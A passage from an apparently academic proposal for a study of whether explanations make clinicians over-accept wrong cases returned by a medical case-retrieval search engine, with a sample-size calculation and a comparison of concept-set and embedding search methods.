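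The main outcome should be how often clinicians accept wrong cases as relevant, reported alongside how often they accept right ones. A hospital could then estimate the effect at its own search engine's error rate, as in the calculation for the dermatology study. Researchers should also record diagnostic accuracy, reading time and trust, but a rise in trust alone shouldn't count as success.

Suppose clinicians accept 60% of wrong cases when they see no explanation, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50% in a second group. At the usual 5% significance level, they need about 384 decisions on wrong cases in each group. The real number is higher because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. If each clinician judges ten wrong cases and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. Each group then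 needs 730 decisions, or 73 clinicians. Three groups need 219 clinicians, and somewhat more to allow for the multiple comparisons. The median study that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed had ten clinicians, but Jabbour and colleagues recruited more than twice the required number.

A larger version could also compare the search methods. Half of each group would see cases ranked by a concept-set search, and the other half would see cases ranked by an embedding search. For the embedding results, the concept list would be only a post hoc explanation and wouldn't show how the cases were ranked. If clinicians relied on both lists equally, they would be trusting the post hoc list too much.
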